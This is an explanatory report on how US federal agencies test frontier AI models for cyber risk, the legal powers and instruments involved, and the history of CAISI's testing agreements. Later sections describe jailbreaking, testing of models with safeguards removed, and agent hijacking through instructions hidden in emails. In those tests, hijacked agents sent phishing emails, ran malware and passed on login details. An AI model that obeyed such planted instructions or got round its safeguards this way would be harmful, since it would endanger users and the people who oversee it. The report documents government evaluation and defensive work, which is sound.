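# How US Federal Agencies Test AI Models for Cyber Risk, and How Such Testing Becomes Guidance, Purchasing Rules and Reporting Duties

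## The agencies involved and the powers they can use

Several US government agencies test frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the best performance available at the time, to see how well they can find and exploit software flaws. The Commerce Department does this through a small testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, known since autumn 2026 as CAISSI). The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and information security agency, runs classified tests. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps decide how the tests work. No federal statute requires developers to submit a model to any of these agencies before release.

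If one of these agencies finds that an unreleased model can break into computer networks without human help, its officials must work out whom they may tell and who, if anyone, can require action. The government has broad powers over its own departments and can use them fairly quickly. Its powers over the company that built the model are limited, and most of them depend on the company wanting something from the government.

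### The testers

CAISI evaluates AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes federal technical standards, and neither can compel a company to do anything. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI and reports more than 40 completed evaluations. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

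NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), Joshua Rudd, then the nominee for director, listed the posts that come with the appointment: Director of NSA, Chief of the Central Security Service, Commander of US Cyber Command, and National Manager for national security systems. The same officer therefore judges how dangerous a model is at hacking and commands the military units that hack. NSA also wants the models for its own use. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference audience, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). However, NSA has no general power to demand a model from a company.

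The Energy Department contributes nuclear expertise, since its laboratories design and maintain the country's warheads. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets separate secrecy rules for nuclear weapons design information, which the general law on federal information security expressly leaves in place. Checking whether a model's answer about a nuclear bomb is correct therefore requires people whom the department has cleared to know the answer. The department's role in cyber testing is less distinctive, though the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's June directive on military and intelligence uses of AI, gave it a part in planning AI computing facilities and an AI test range.

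### Civilian systems and national security systems

A government computer system's purpose helps determine which officials can give orders about it. A system counts as a national security system if it is used for intelligence work, code-making and code-breaking, military command or weapons, is otherwise critical to a military or intelligence mission, or holds classified information. Congress put that definition into the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 44* (2024). Routine payroll, finance and logistics systems do not qualify merely because the military depends on them.

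Most federal systems that are not national security systems are treated as civilian. The exceptions are some Defense Department and intelligence systems that fall outside the national security definition but would cripple the mission if someone broke into them. Congress gave the main policy powers over these systems to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, and excluded Homeland Security. A single department can run both national security and civilian systems. For example, the State Department's classified network and its visa website are subject to different rules.

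The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets information security policy for civilian agencies. Because this White House office also assembles the president's budget, its memoranda to agencies carry some weight beyond their legal force. The Department of Homeland Security administers the policy day to day through CISA, mainly by issuing Binding Operational Directives. Congress defined such a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal systems against a known or reasonably suspected threat. When the danger is substantial, the Secretary of Homeland Security can also issue an emergency directive ordering any lawful action on a civilian agency's system, including a system that a contractor runs for the agency. The Secretary must use the least intrusive means for the shortest practicable period. Since 2021 the department has also been able to search these networks for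 intruders and weaknesses without first asking the agency.

These powers apply only to the government's own systems. If a model finds a vulnerability in a widely used email server during testing, CISA can order every federal civilian agency to patch or disconnect the server by a set date. A hospital running the same server would receive an advisory, which it may ignore.

The equivalent body for national security systems is the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for these systems across departments. It dates from National Security Directive 42, issued in 1990, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). NSA's director does much of the practical work as National Manager, and in January 2022 President Biden gave the National Manager power to issue directives modelled on CISA's.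 In NSPM-11, President Trump gave the Committee and OMB 90 days to write a policy on the use of AI in national security systems, and told them to match OMB's rules for the rest of government as closely as possible.

FISMA requires OMB to coordinate work on standards so that NIST's standards and those for national security systems complement each other as far as feasible. But Homeland Security cannot tell Commerce what to put in NIST's standards. CISA can order an agency to act on a risk and CAISI can measure that risk, but neither can instruct the other.

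### Who may hear of a test result

A result about an unreleased model usually contains company secrets, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose those without legal authority. Since 2021, FISMA has provided some authority by stating that the head of any agency "may disclose" information to Homeland Security to protect information systems from cybersecurity risks, even where another law would forbid it. On its face, this lets Commerce warn CISA about a dangerous model but does not require it to. The provision does not apply to national security systems or to the sensitive Defense and intelligence systems, so warnings about those need other legal authority.

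Much of the sharing happens during testing, because people from other agencies help with it. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), and *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists its participants as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, NSA, and the National Institutes of Health. An expert who takes part in a test already knows the result, but whether they may act on it at their home agency depends on the terms the developer agreed to.

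If NSA produces the finding, classification further restricts access to people with clearance and a need to know, who may not include the developer. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, leaves it to officials to share NSA's assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

### Coordinators, buyers and regulators

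Two White House offices are meant to coordinate these agencies. National Security Council staff convene departments on security questions and prepare decisions for the president. The National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cybersecurity policy and has no general power to give agencies orders, but has more influence than that suggests. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the June order into effect, and CAISI did. Senator Ted Budd took up the reports in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), which is not binding. In October 2026 Trump added another coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence.

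The Treasury Department leads federal work on the security of banks and markets, which is why Trump's cyber order on AI gives it a prominent role. The order puts Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for software flaws and names it, along with NSA and CISA, to set up the classified testing. The department itself relies mostly on persuasion. Binding supervision of banks is the job of the banking regulators, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau within Treasury. These regulators can require a bank to fix its systems, but they have no comparable power over AI developers.

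The General Services Administration (GSA) and the Defense Department can set terms for AI companies that want their business, although neither agency regulates AI. GSA negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, and the Defense Department buys for the military on a far larger scale than any other agency. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GSA has also worked with CAISI on ways of evaluating AI systems.

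The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has the hardest power over developers because it administers export controls. It can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals, and it can punish violations. Congress also exempted its rules from the usual public comment procedure, so it can issue them quickly. Defense One reported that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, during an export control dispute between the company and the administration. Export control is a blunt way to deal with a dangerous model because the law governs who receives a technology and has little to do with whether its maker tested it well.

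### The instruments

These officials act through a few legal instruments, which differ in whom they bind and how easily they outlast the president who used them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How officials enforce it | How easily a later president can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Executive agencies and their officials | Presidential supervision and the power to dismiss | At once, with a new order |
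| OMB memorandum | The Director of OMB | Executive agencies, with national security systems mostly outside | OMB oversight, budget pressure, reports to Congress | Easily; OMB replaces it with a new memorandum |
| Binding Operational Directive | Homeland Security, through CISA | Civilian federal agencies, including for systems that contractors run for them | A statutory duty on agency heads; CISA monitors, OMB holds agencies to account | Easily; Homeland Security can revoke it, and OMB can repeal one that conflicts with its policy |
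| NIST standard | The Secretary of Commerce, on the basis of NIST's work | Federal agencies, once the Secretary makes it compulsory; national security systems have separate standards | OMB oversight and yearly independent evaluations | Fairly easily; the president may disapprove or modify it in the public interest |
| NIST guideline | NIST | Nobody by itself; OMB policy or a contract can make it a requirement | None of its own | Easily; NIST withdraws or rewrites it |
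| Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) clause | The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA, through the FAR Council | Companies that sign a contract containing it | Withheld payment, termination, exclusion from future contracts, fraud suits over false claims | Slowly by amendment, usually with public comment; faster if agencies get permission to deviate |
| Regulation after notice and comment | An agency to which Congress has given rulemaking power | Any company or person within the statute's scope | Fines, license denials, court orders | Slowly; it takes a new rulemaking with reasons that survive in court |
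| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Whomever Congress names | Agencies, prosecutors and courts | Not alone; repeal needs Congress, though a president can neglect enforcement |

Under the statute reproduced by FindLaw, the Secretary of Commerce prescribes standards based on NIST's work and makes them compulsory for federal agencies to the extent the Secretary finds necessary. The president can disapprove or modify these standards, according to the version at OpenJurist. A NIST guideline on testing AI models is not compulsory in this way, but it can become a requirement if OMB tells agencies to follow it or a purchasing officer copies it into a contract.

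A single policy often passes through several of these instruments. In December 2022 Congress passed a law to remove TikTok from government devices and gave OMB 60 days to write the standards for doing so. OMB issued its memorandum to agencies in February 2023. In June the FAR Council added a clause to federal contracts that extended the ban to devices contractors use for government work. Moving from statute to contract clause took about five months for a policy that covered one app and had a clear order from Congress.

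Presidential directives are the quickest to issue and revoke. National Security Memorandum 25, Biden's directive on AI in national security, lasted about nineteen months. Trump revoked it and the guidance under it in one sentence of the White House memorandum that replaced it.

### Binding agencies and binding companies

The president can tell executive branch officials what to do, but an order that compels private companies needs a basis in an act of Congress or the Constitution. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court struck the order down in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because it had neither basis. An executive order without a statute authorizing it would face the same problem if it required AI developers to hand over their models for testing.

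Under the standard clauses at the end of the June 2026 order, officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law" and with whatever money Congress has provided, and nobody can sue the government to enforce it. This applies to companies too. If a developer lent the government a model and somebody leaked it, the developer could not sue based on the order's promise of confidentiality. It would have to rely on its agreement with the agency or on a statute.

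In the AI executive order, Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models should "be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing requirement. That section gives no agency a licensing power, but it doesn't take away powers that an agency already has from Congress, and a separate clause preserves those. An export license requirement, for example, would not violate the order. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance on AI products, which goes further than the text does.

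Presidents who want to reach companies have three usual ways round the limit: contracts, statutes already on the books, and voluntary agreements.

As a customer, the government can set terms in its contracts, but Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021, which the U.S. Code prints as a note to FISMA, shows that this takes several steps. The order declared it federal policy that technology suppliers "must promptly report" cyber incidents to the agencies they serve. To give that policy effect, Biden told Homeland Security to recommend contract language within 45 days, including a three-day limit for reporting the most severe incidents, and told the FAR Council to publish a proposal for public comment within 90 days after that. A company would have no duty to report under this policy until it signed a contract containing the finished clause.

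NSPM-11 also uses federal contracts to influence companies, but more bluntly. Trump directed defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and to apply this to subcontractors as well. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's broad principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). Those requirements would govern the systems the government buys, but they would not stop the same company from releasing an untested model to the public, and a company with no federal customers could disregard them.

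Existing statutes bind everyone within their scope, whether or not they sell to the government, but Congress wrote them for other purposes. Examples are export control law and the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute on industrial supply for national defense. In October 2023, Biden relied on that act in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but left the statute in force. Criminal law is also available, and in the June 2026 order Trump told the Attorney General to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecution can punish an attacker after an attack, but it gives no one the power to hold back a model because of its test results alone.

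Nearly all pre-release testing depends on voluntary agreements. CAISI's agreements let government experts examine models before the public can use them, and they can be quicker to arrange and change than any rule. But they last only as long as the company finds them worthwhile. If CAISI found that our hypothetical model could break into networks and its developer planned to release it anyway, CAISI could object and warn other agencies, and CISA could tell civilian agencies to strengthen their defenses. The release could still go ahead unless a contract term or an export restriction applied.

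One part of the June order does not require the developer's consent. NSA can assess a model and label it a "covered frontier model", meaning its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that the developer can neither see the benchmark nor contest the result, and chooses only whether to hand over access. He is right about how the process works, but the order attaches no legal duty to the label, so its effect on a company will depend on how purchasing officers, export officials and private customers respond to it.

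## How federal testing of frontier models began

In the summer of 2023, no federal agency was responsible for testing frontier models before their release. By the end of 2024, the Commerce Department had an institute to do this, two developers had agreed to give the institute early access to new models, and President Biden had divided the work among Commerce, NSA and the Energy Department. President Trump revoked the executive order that had led to much of this on his first day back in office, but most of the testing arrangements remained in place.

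### Company promises and an executive order

The Biden administration started by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The testing was to cover cyber and biological risks, among others, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Where a commitment mentioned particular systems, it covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", as the think tank CNAS (2023) noted, so it excluded models already on the market. The companies could also choose their own outside testers, since the government had no team to offer them.

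In October 2023, President Biden used his authority over federal agencies to issue an order on AI. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that poses a serious security risk or could easily be modified to pose one. One of its examples was a model that automates the discovery and exploitation of software flaws across many targets. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such use, so officials would be assessing what it could do without them.

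Biden then gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, and to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Energy Department also had 270 days to plan test facilities and tools for spotting nuclear, chemical, biological and infrastructure threats in a model's answers. The Defense Department and Homeland Security each had 180 days to complete a pilot project that used AI to find and fix flaws in government systems. Biden also told the Commerce Department to make developers report on their largest models.

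The order included a route from voluntary guidance to binding rules. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's general framework for managing AI risk into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure operators. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps toward making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. If both stages had taken the full time allowed, the second would have ended in late December 2024, about four weeks before Biden left office.

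### The AI Safety Institute and its consortium

Within days of the order, the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. According to MeriTalk, the institute's first tasks included working on standards for testing AI models and providing test environments for researchers.

Accounts differ on whether the order created the institute, which affects what revoking the order could do to it. Fortune (2026) reported that Biden created the institute through the order. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* said that NIST set it up at Biden's direction to support the duties he had given Commerce. ARI's *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?* argued that Commerce had created it under existing powers. ARI, an advocacy group, had lobbied for the institute and so had an interest in that answer,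 but the order supports it. Biden assigned the testing guidelines to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, in a provision that does not mention an institute. Revoking the order would therefore end the institute's main assignment without abolishing the institute.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly the institute's first director in February 2024. By January 2025 the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco, some of them from Stanford and MIT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025). That was a small staff for an assignment covering hacking, biology, chemistry and autonomous behavior. Still, NIST counted five products that it and the institute had delivered in response to the order, including guidance on preventing misuse of powerful models and Dioptra, open-source software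 for testing how models respond to attacks.

NIST also set up a consortium through which companies, universities and other organizations could contribute to AI measurement. It started with about 200 members in February 2024 and grew to about 280. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* pointed out that NIST published no records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so it is hard to establish what the members did together. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name, making it the NIST AI Consortium, and asked existing members to sign an amendment accepting its new scope. MeriTalk lists six task groups, including one on chemical and biological security but none specifically on cyber risk.

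### The first agreements with developers

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, and to work with it on ways to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on giving the companies feedback. The announcement mentioned no power to delay a release.

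These agreements went further than the 2023 promises because a government body would now do some of the outside testing. They also went further than Order 14110, which required developers to report their own test results but not to hand over a model. But only two of the original seven companies had signed. The institute and its British counterpart published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December.

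### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

The agreements gave Commerce access to models, but Commerce lacked the classified knowledge needed to judge some of the models' answers. *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) addressed this by assigning subjects to agencies. Biden signed it as National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October.

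| Agency | Subject | Type of testing | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models acting autonomously | Unclassified | Pursue tests of at least two models before release, by April 2025 |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Offensive cyber operations | Classified | Develop a rapid testing capability, by February 2025 |
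| Energy, mainly through its nuclear security agency | Nuclear and radiological risks | Classified and unclassified | Seek to develop a rapid testing capability, by February 2025; complete initial evaluations of one model, by April 2025 |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the institute together | Chemical and biological threats | Classified | Write a plan for future tests, by May 2025 |

The institute and NSA would both test models for cyber risk, with the institute running the unclassified tests and NSA the classified ones. The classified tests were to measure how far a misused model could speed up offensive cyber operations. Biden gave Commerce the lead on unclassified testing before release and described the classified work as complementary. CISA had the smaller role of helping to apply the institute's guidance.

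He also required any agency that conducted or funded safety tests of AI to share the results with the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules protecting classified information. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would normally be the one to tell the developer and recommend what to do. Within 270 days, and every year after that, the institute had to send the president a report on its findings, whether any fixes had worked and how good the testing methods were.

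Developers did not have to take part in these tests. The institute's tests were "subject to private sector cooperation", and Biden described the classified tests as voluntary too. He also kept safety testing separate from purchasing. An agency that wanted to use a model for national security work would have to judge for itself whether the model was suitable.

The shortest deadline for any of the testing work was 120 days, which ended on 21 February 2025, a month into the next presidency. Officials in the new administration would therefore have to carry out the division of labor that Biden had designed.

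### The TRAINS Taskforce

The memorandum directed agencies to coordinate but did not specify a forum. On 20 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election, the institute announced the TRAINS Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* presented the taskforce as a way to implement the memorandum. The first members included the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office from the Defense Department, ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health.

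The members were to contribute specialists and technical facilities, develop new tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming. This work ranged from cybersecurity and critical infrastructure to conventional military capabilities. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of the ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024).

As NIST describes it, the taskforce had no budget or legal powers of its own. Each agency kept its own powers and lent staff to a common effort. This made the taskforce easy to set up and left a new administration little to repeal, though Trump's officials could have ended it by no longer sending staff. According to NIST's updated account, the taskforce had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. The size of that increase depends on whether NIST counts bodies such as NSA and CISA separately from their departments.

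### What the revocation removed

Trump campaigned on a Republican platform that called Order 14110 dangerous and promised to repeal it, according to The National. He revoked it on 20 January 2025 as part of a long list of revocations. Three days later he signed another order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2025).

The losses were mostly duties placed on agencies and developers. The legal basis for requiring developers to report ended before Commerce had finished its proposed rule on regular reporting. The Energy Department was no longer under orders to build test facilities, and nobody had instructions to turn the infrastructure guidelines into requirements. NIST's published guidance remained available. ARI expected staff to avoid starting new work during the review and to continue existing work if the new administration approved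 it.

The institute kept going after the revocation. The consortium did too, according to Technical.ly's *Trump revokes Biden's AI order, but safety consortium won't yet dissolve*, published that week. But the institute's position was weak. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, noted that Trump's January order did not address the institute's future. Kelly left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an international meeting in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

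The October 2024 memorandum remained formally in force throughout 2025. LawAI, a legal research group, had pointed out that Trump could rescind it on his first day, but in April WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) listed it among the Biden directives still in effect. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, "rescinds and replaces" it, which would have been unnecessary if it had already lapsed. Even so, agencies may not have followed it. Biden had issued it to fulfill an instruction in Order 14110, so officials could reasonably have treated it as subject to Trump's review.

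NSPM-11, which eventually replaced Biden's memorandum, changed the testing arrangement considerably. Trump did not address it to the Commerce Department, and the published text does not require anyone to send test results to CAISI. He did ask NSA and the Director of National Intelligence for standard methods of testing AI for national security. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House justified the replacement by saying that Biden's memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers. Neither complaint is about how Commerce and NSA had divided the testing of dangerous capabilities.

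### A new name and a narrower mission

ARI had predicted in January 2025 that the institute would at least get a new name stressing innovation and American leadership. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he made resisting burdensome foreign rules on American technology part of the center's mission.

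Much of the testing work stayed the same. Lutnick told CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's memorandum had assigned the institute all three. Lutnick left out the memorandum's other set of subjects, which covered discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression. He added the evaluation of foreign AI systems, including whether their makers had hidden backdoors in them.

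Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed this direction by recommending that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that had expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. It said CAISI should also examine the security of rival countries' systems, compare their capabilities with those of American systems, and keep its tests up to date with help from national security agencies and research institutions. The plan also recommended recruiting leading AI researchers to CAISI and other agencies, and gave the consortium a role in developing measurement methods that would "promote the development of AI", as quoted by FedScoop. These policy recommendations were addressed to agencies and placed no duty on any company.

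CAISI acted on the plan within months. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them. Anthropic also described its continuing work with CAISI on Anthropic's safeguards. The relationships that began with the August 2024 agreements were therefore still leading to tests a year later, after the president and the center's name had changed.

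### Whether company support explains the survival

A common explanation is that the agreements lasted because companies wanted them, and there is decent evidence that companies did want them. ARI and a technology trade association had assembled more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, to ask Congress to make the institute permanent in law. When the Trump administration invited comments on its plan in early 2025, some AI companies asked it to keep the institute so that outside testing could continue, WilmerHale reported. Others suggested making the institute a "front door" to the government.

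They had commercial reasons for this. WilmerHale also found that major developers wanted a federal role because they feared a different set of rules in every state, and a company that already worked with a federal testing body could argue that state rules were unnecessary. These were public comments from companies seeking favorable policy, so they are better evidence of what companies found useful to request than of how much they valued the tests. OpenAI's account of the flaws in ChatGPT Agent is more persuasive evidence that the tests were valuable, since government hackers gave the company useful help for free.

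But company support did not decide everything. Congress had not passed the law the coalition wanted by the end of 2025, and the institute's supporters could not keep its name or its full mission. The agreements also had a legal advantage, because they did not rest on Order 14110 and so were unaffected when it was revoked. And the new administration had its own uses for CAISI, especially assessing Chinese models.

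The end of the reporting duty fits the explanation, since the duty was the compulsory part of Biden's program. But it fits equally well with the new administration's dislike of regulation, and with Commerce not having finished its rule. CAISI could not test an unreleased model without the company's consent. It is harder to say whether that consent also persuaded Trump's officials to keep CAISI. Through 2025 the companies and the administration both wanted the testing to continue, so the record contains no case in which only one of them wanted to stop.

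## How the Commerce Department's AI center tests a model with other agencies

A CAISI examination starts with an agreement between the center and the developer. CAISI then gets access to the model, picks the tests, brings in specialists from other agencies and reports privately to the company. Sometimes it also publishes a result. CAISI does not appear to have released a step-by-step account of any recent examination of an unreleased American model, so the sequence below draws on its announcements, a NIST slide deck, company statements and the much fuller reports on Chinese models. Some steps are still undocumented.

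### The agreement

CAISI and the developer first sign a memorandum of understanding. According to slides NIST (2026) prepared for its outside advisers, these memoranda give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release, and CAISI shares its results in confidence to help improve safeguards and testing methods. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers can probe the model for security holes and jailbreak it, meaning get around its refusals with specially worded requests.

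On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Gold's *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* reports that Anthropic's Mythos, which the company was not yet comfortable releasing to the public, had alarmed governments, banks and utilities over the previous month. The agreements let government experts evaluate models before and after public release and do research with the companies. They also allow testing in classified settings. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* counts five major developers that now give CAISI early access.

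The other two are OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed in August 2024. NIST said the May agreements build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified those partnerships as the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. NIST did not say what had changed or whether all five companies now have the same terms. Its March slides list "3 MOUs with Frontier labs, UK AISI, GSA", although CAISI had announced agreements with only two developers by then. A third developer may have signed early, or the "3" may count the frontier labs as one partner, alongside UK AISI and GSA.

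The May announcement did not include the text of the agreements, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much notice a developer gives before a release, how long the testers have, or whether the company can block publication.

Microsoft has said more about its agreement than Google or xAI. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work that uses shared datasets and procedures for adversarial assessments, which test for misuse, failures and unexpected behavior. Microsoft also signed a parallel agreement with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart. Google declined to comment further to CNN and xAI did not respond, so it is unclear whether their agreements include similar research.

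NIST's total of more than 40 completed evaluations is also hard to interpret. It includes evaluations of some state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May 2026, but it seems to include testing after release too, and NIST did not break it down by company or subject. CAISI and its predecessor had published results for only a handful of models by then, so outsiders can check very few of the evaluations.

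### Access to the model

For its July 2026 report on a Chinese model, CAISI tested OpenAI and Anthropic models by sending them tasks through cloud services, so it did not need to hold copies of the models. CAISI probably tests unreleased models in a similar way, but it has not described that setup.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Commercial models usually have two kinds of safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and separate software screens its inputs and outputs. For the capability tests in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI used versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the screening software switched off but the refusal training intact. The scores may therefore be higher than the public could get from the same models, but lower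 than the models could reach if they never refused.

UK AISI seems to have had deeper access on at least one occasion. CyberScoop reported that between May and August 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, as well as test models with the guardrails removed, for work on biological misuse. No documentation shows whether CAISI gets the same material for cyber tests.

CAISI also needs people and computing power to use its access. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told CNN that CAISI has far less of both than the big technology companies, and that the May partnerships could bring in more resources.

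### The tests and the agency experts

CAISI runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and national security tests covering cyber, chemical and biological risks. It also tests how easily an attacker can take over an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. Many of these tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that testers use to compare models. Some are public, and others are private ones that CAISI built with universities and federal agencies. CAISI gets access to more through research agreements with organizations such as METR, RAND and SecureBio.

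Other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST, which calls CAISI the "central hub" for testing models across the government, says evaluators from these agencies may join an examination and regularly give feedback. For example, a specialist from an agency that defends power plants can judge whether a model's plan for attacking one could work.

Little is on record about how this joint testing works day to day. NIST has not published which agencies joined which tests, how they settle disagreements about a result, or whether an agency can insist on a test that the developer doesn't want.

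It is also unclear from the public description how widely the findings may be shared and used. According to the slides, one of the taskforce's goals is to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". But the same slides describe confidential sharing under the company agreements as a way to improve safeguards and testing methods. A report on how well a model hacks could be useful to the NSA's spies for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The agreements may well permit that use.

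### Testing in classified settings

Classified testing is the least documented part of the process. The May agreements support it, but NIST has not said whether CAISI has done any under them.

Testers presumably can't type a classified question into an ordinary commercial service, because the question would pass through computers that the government has not approved for secrets. Either the developer has to put a copy of the model on an approved system, or the testers have to collect unclassified answers and judge them in private. The first option gives better tests, but the developer has to let its most valuable product run where it may not be able to monitor it. NIST has not said which option CAISI uses. NSA's classified benchmark is separate from this work.

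### The report to the developer

CAISI reports its results to the developer in confidence. The form of the report and any deadline for responding to it are not public, and outsiders learn a report's contents only if the developer or CAISI discloses them.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the best public example, the repair of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's engineers first thought the product's flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. The researchers then combined the flaws with a known technique for hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent about half the time, CyberScoop reported. NIST said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had made concrete security improvements as a result of CAISI's work with UK AISI.

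OpenAI already knew about the weaknesses but had judged them harmless until someone outside the company persisted and showed that they weren't. This is still a favorable sample, because companies have little reason to write blog posts about government findings they ignored. CAISI has not published how often developers act on its reports or whether it routinely tests the fixes.

### What CAISI has published

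CAISI's recent published evaluations have mostly been of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. The White House ordered a halt in publication in June 2026, but reports on two Chinese models are dated July 2026.

The series began in September 2025 with three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models trailed the most in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model.

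CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those built on the American frontier models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. R1-0528 also complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

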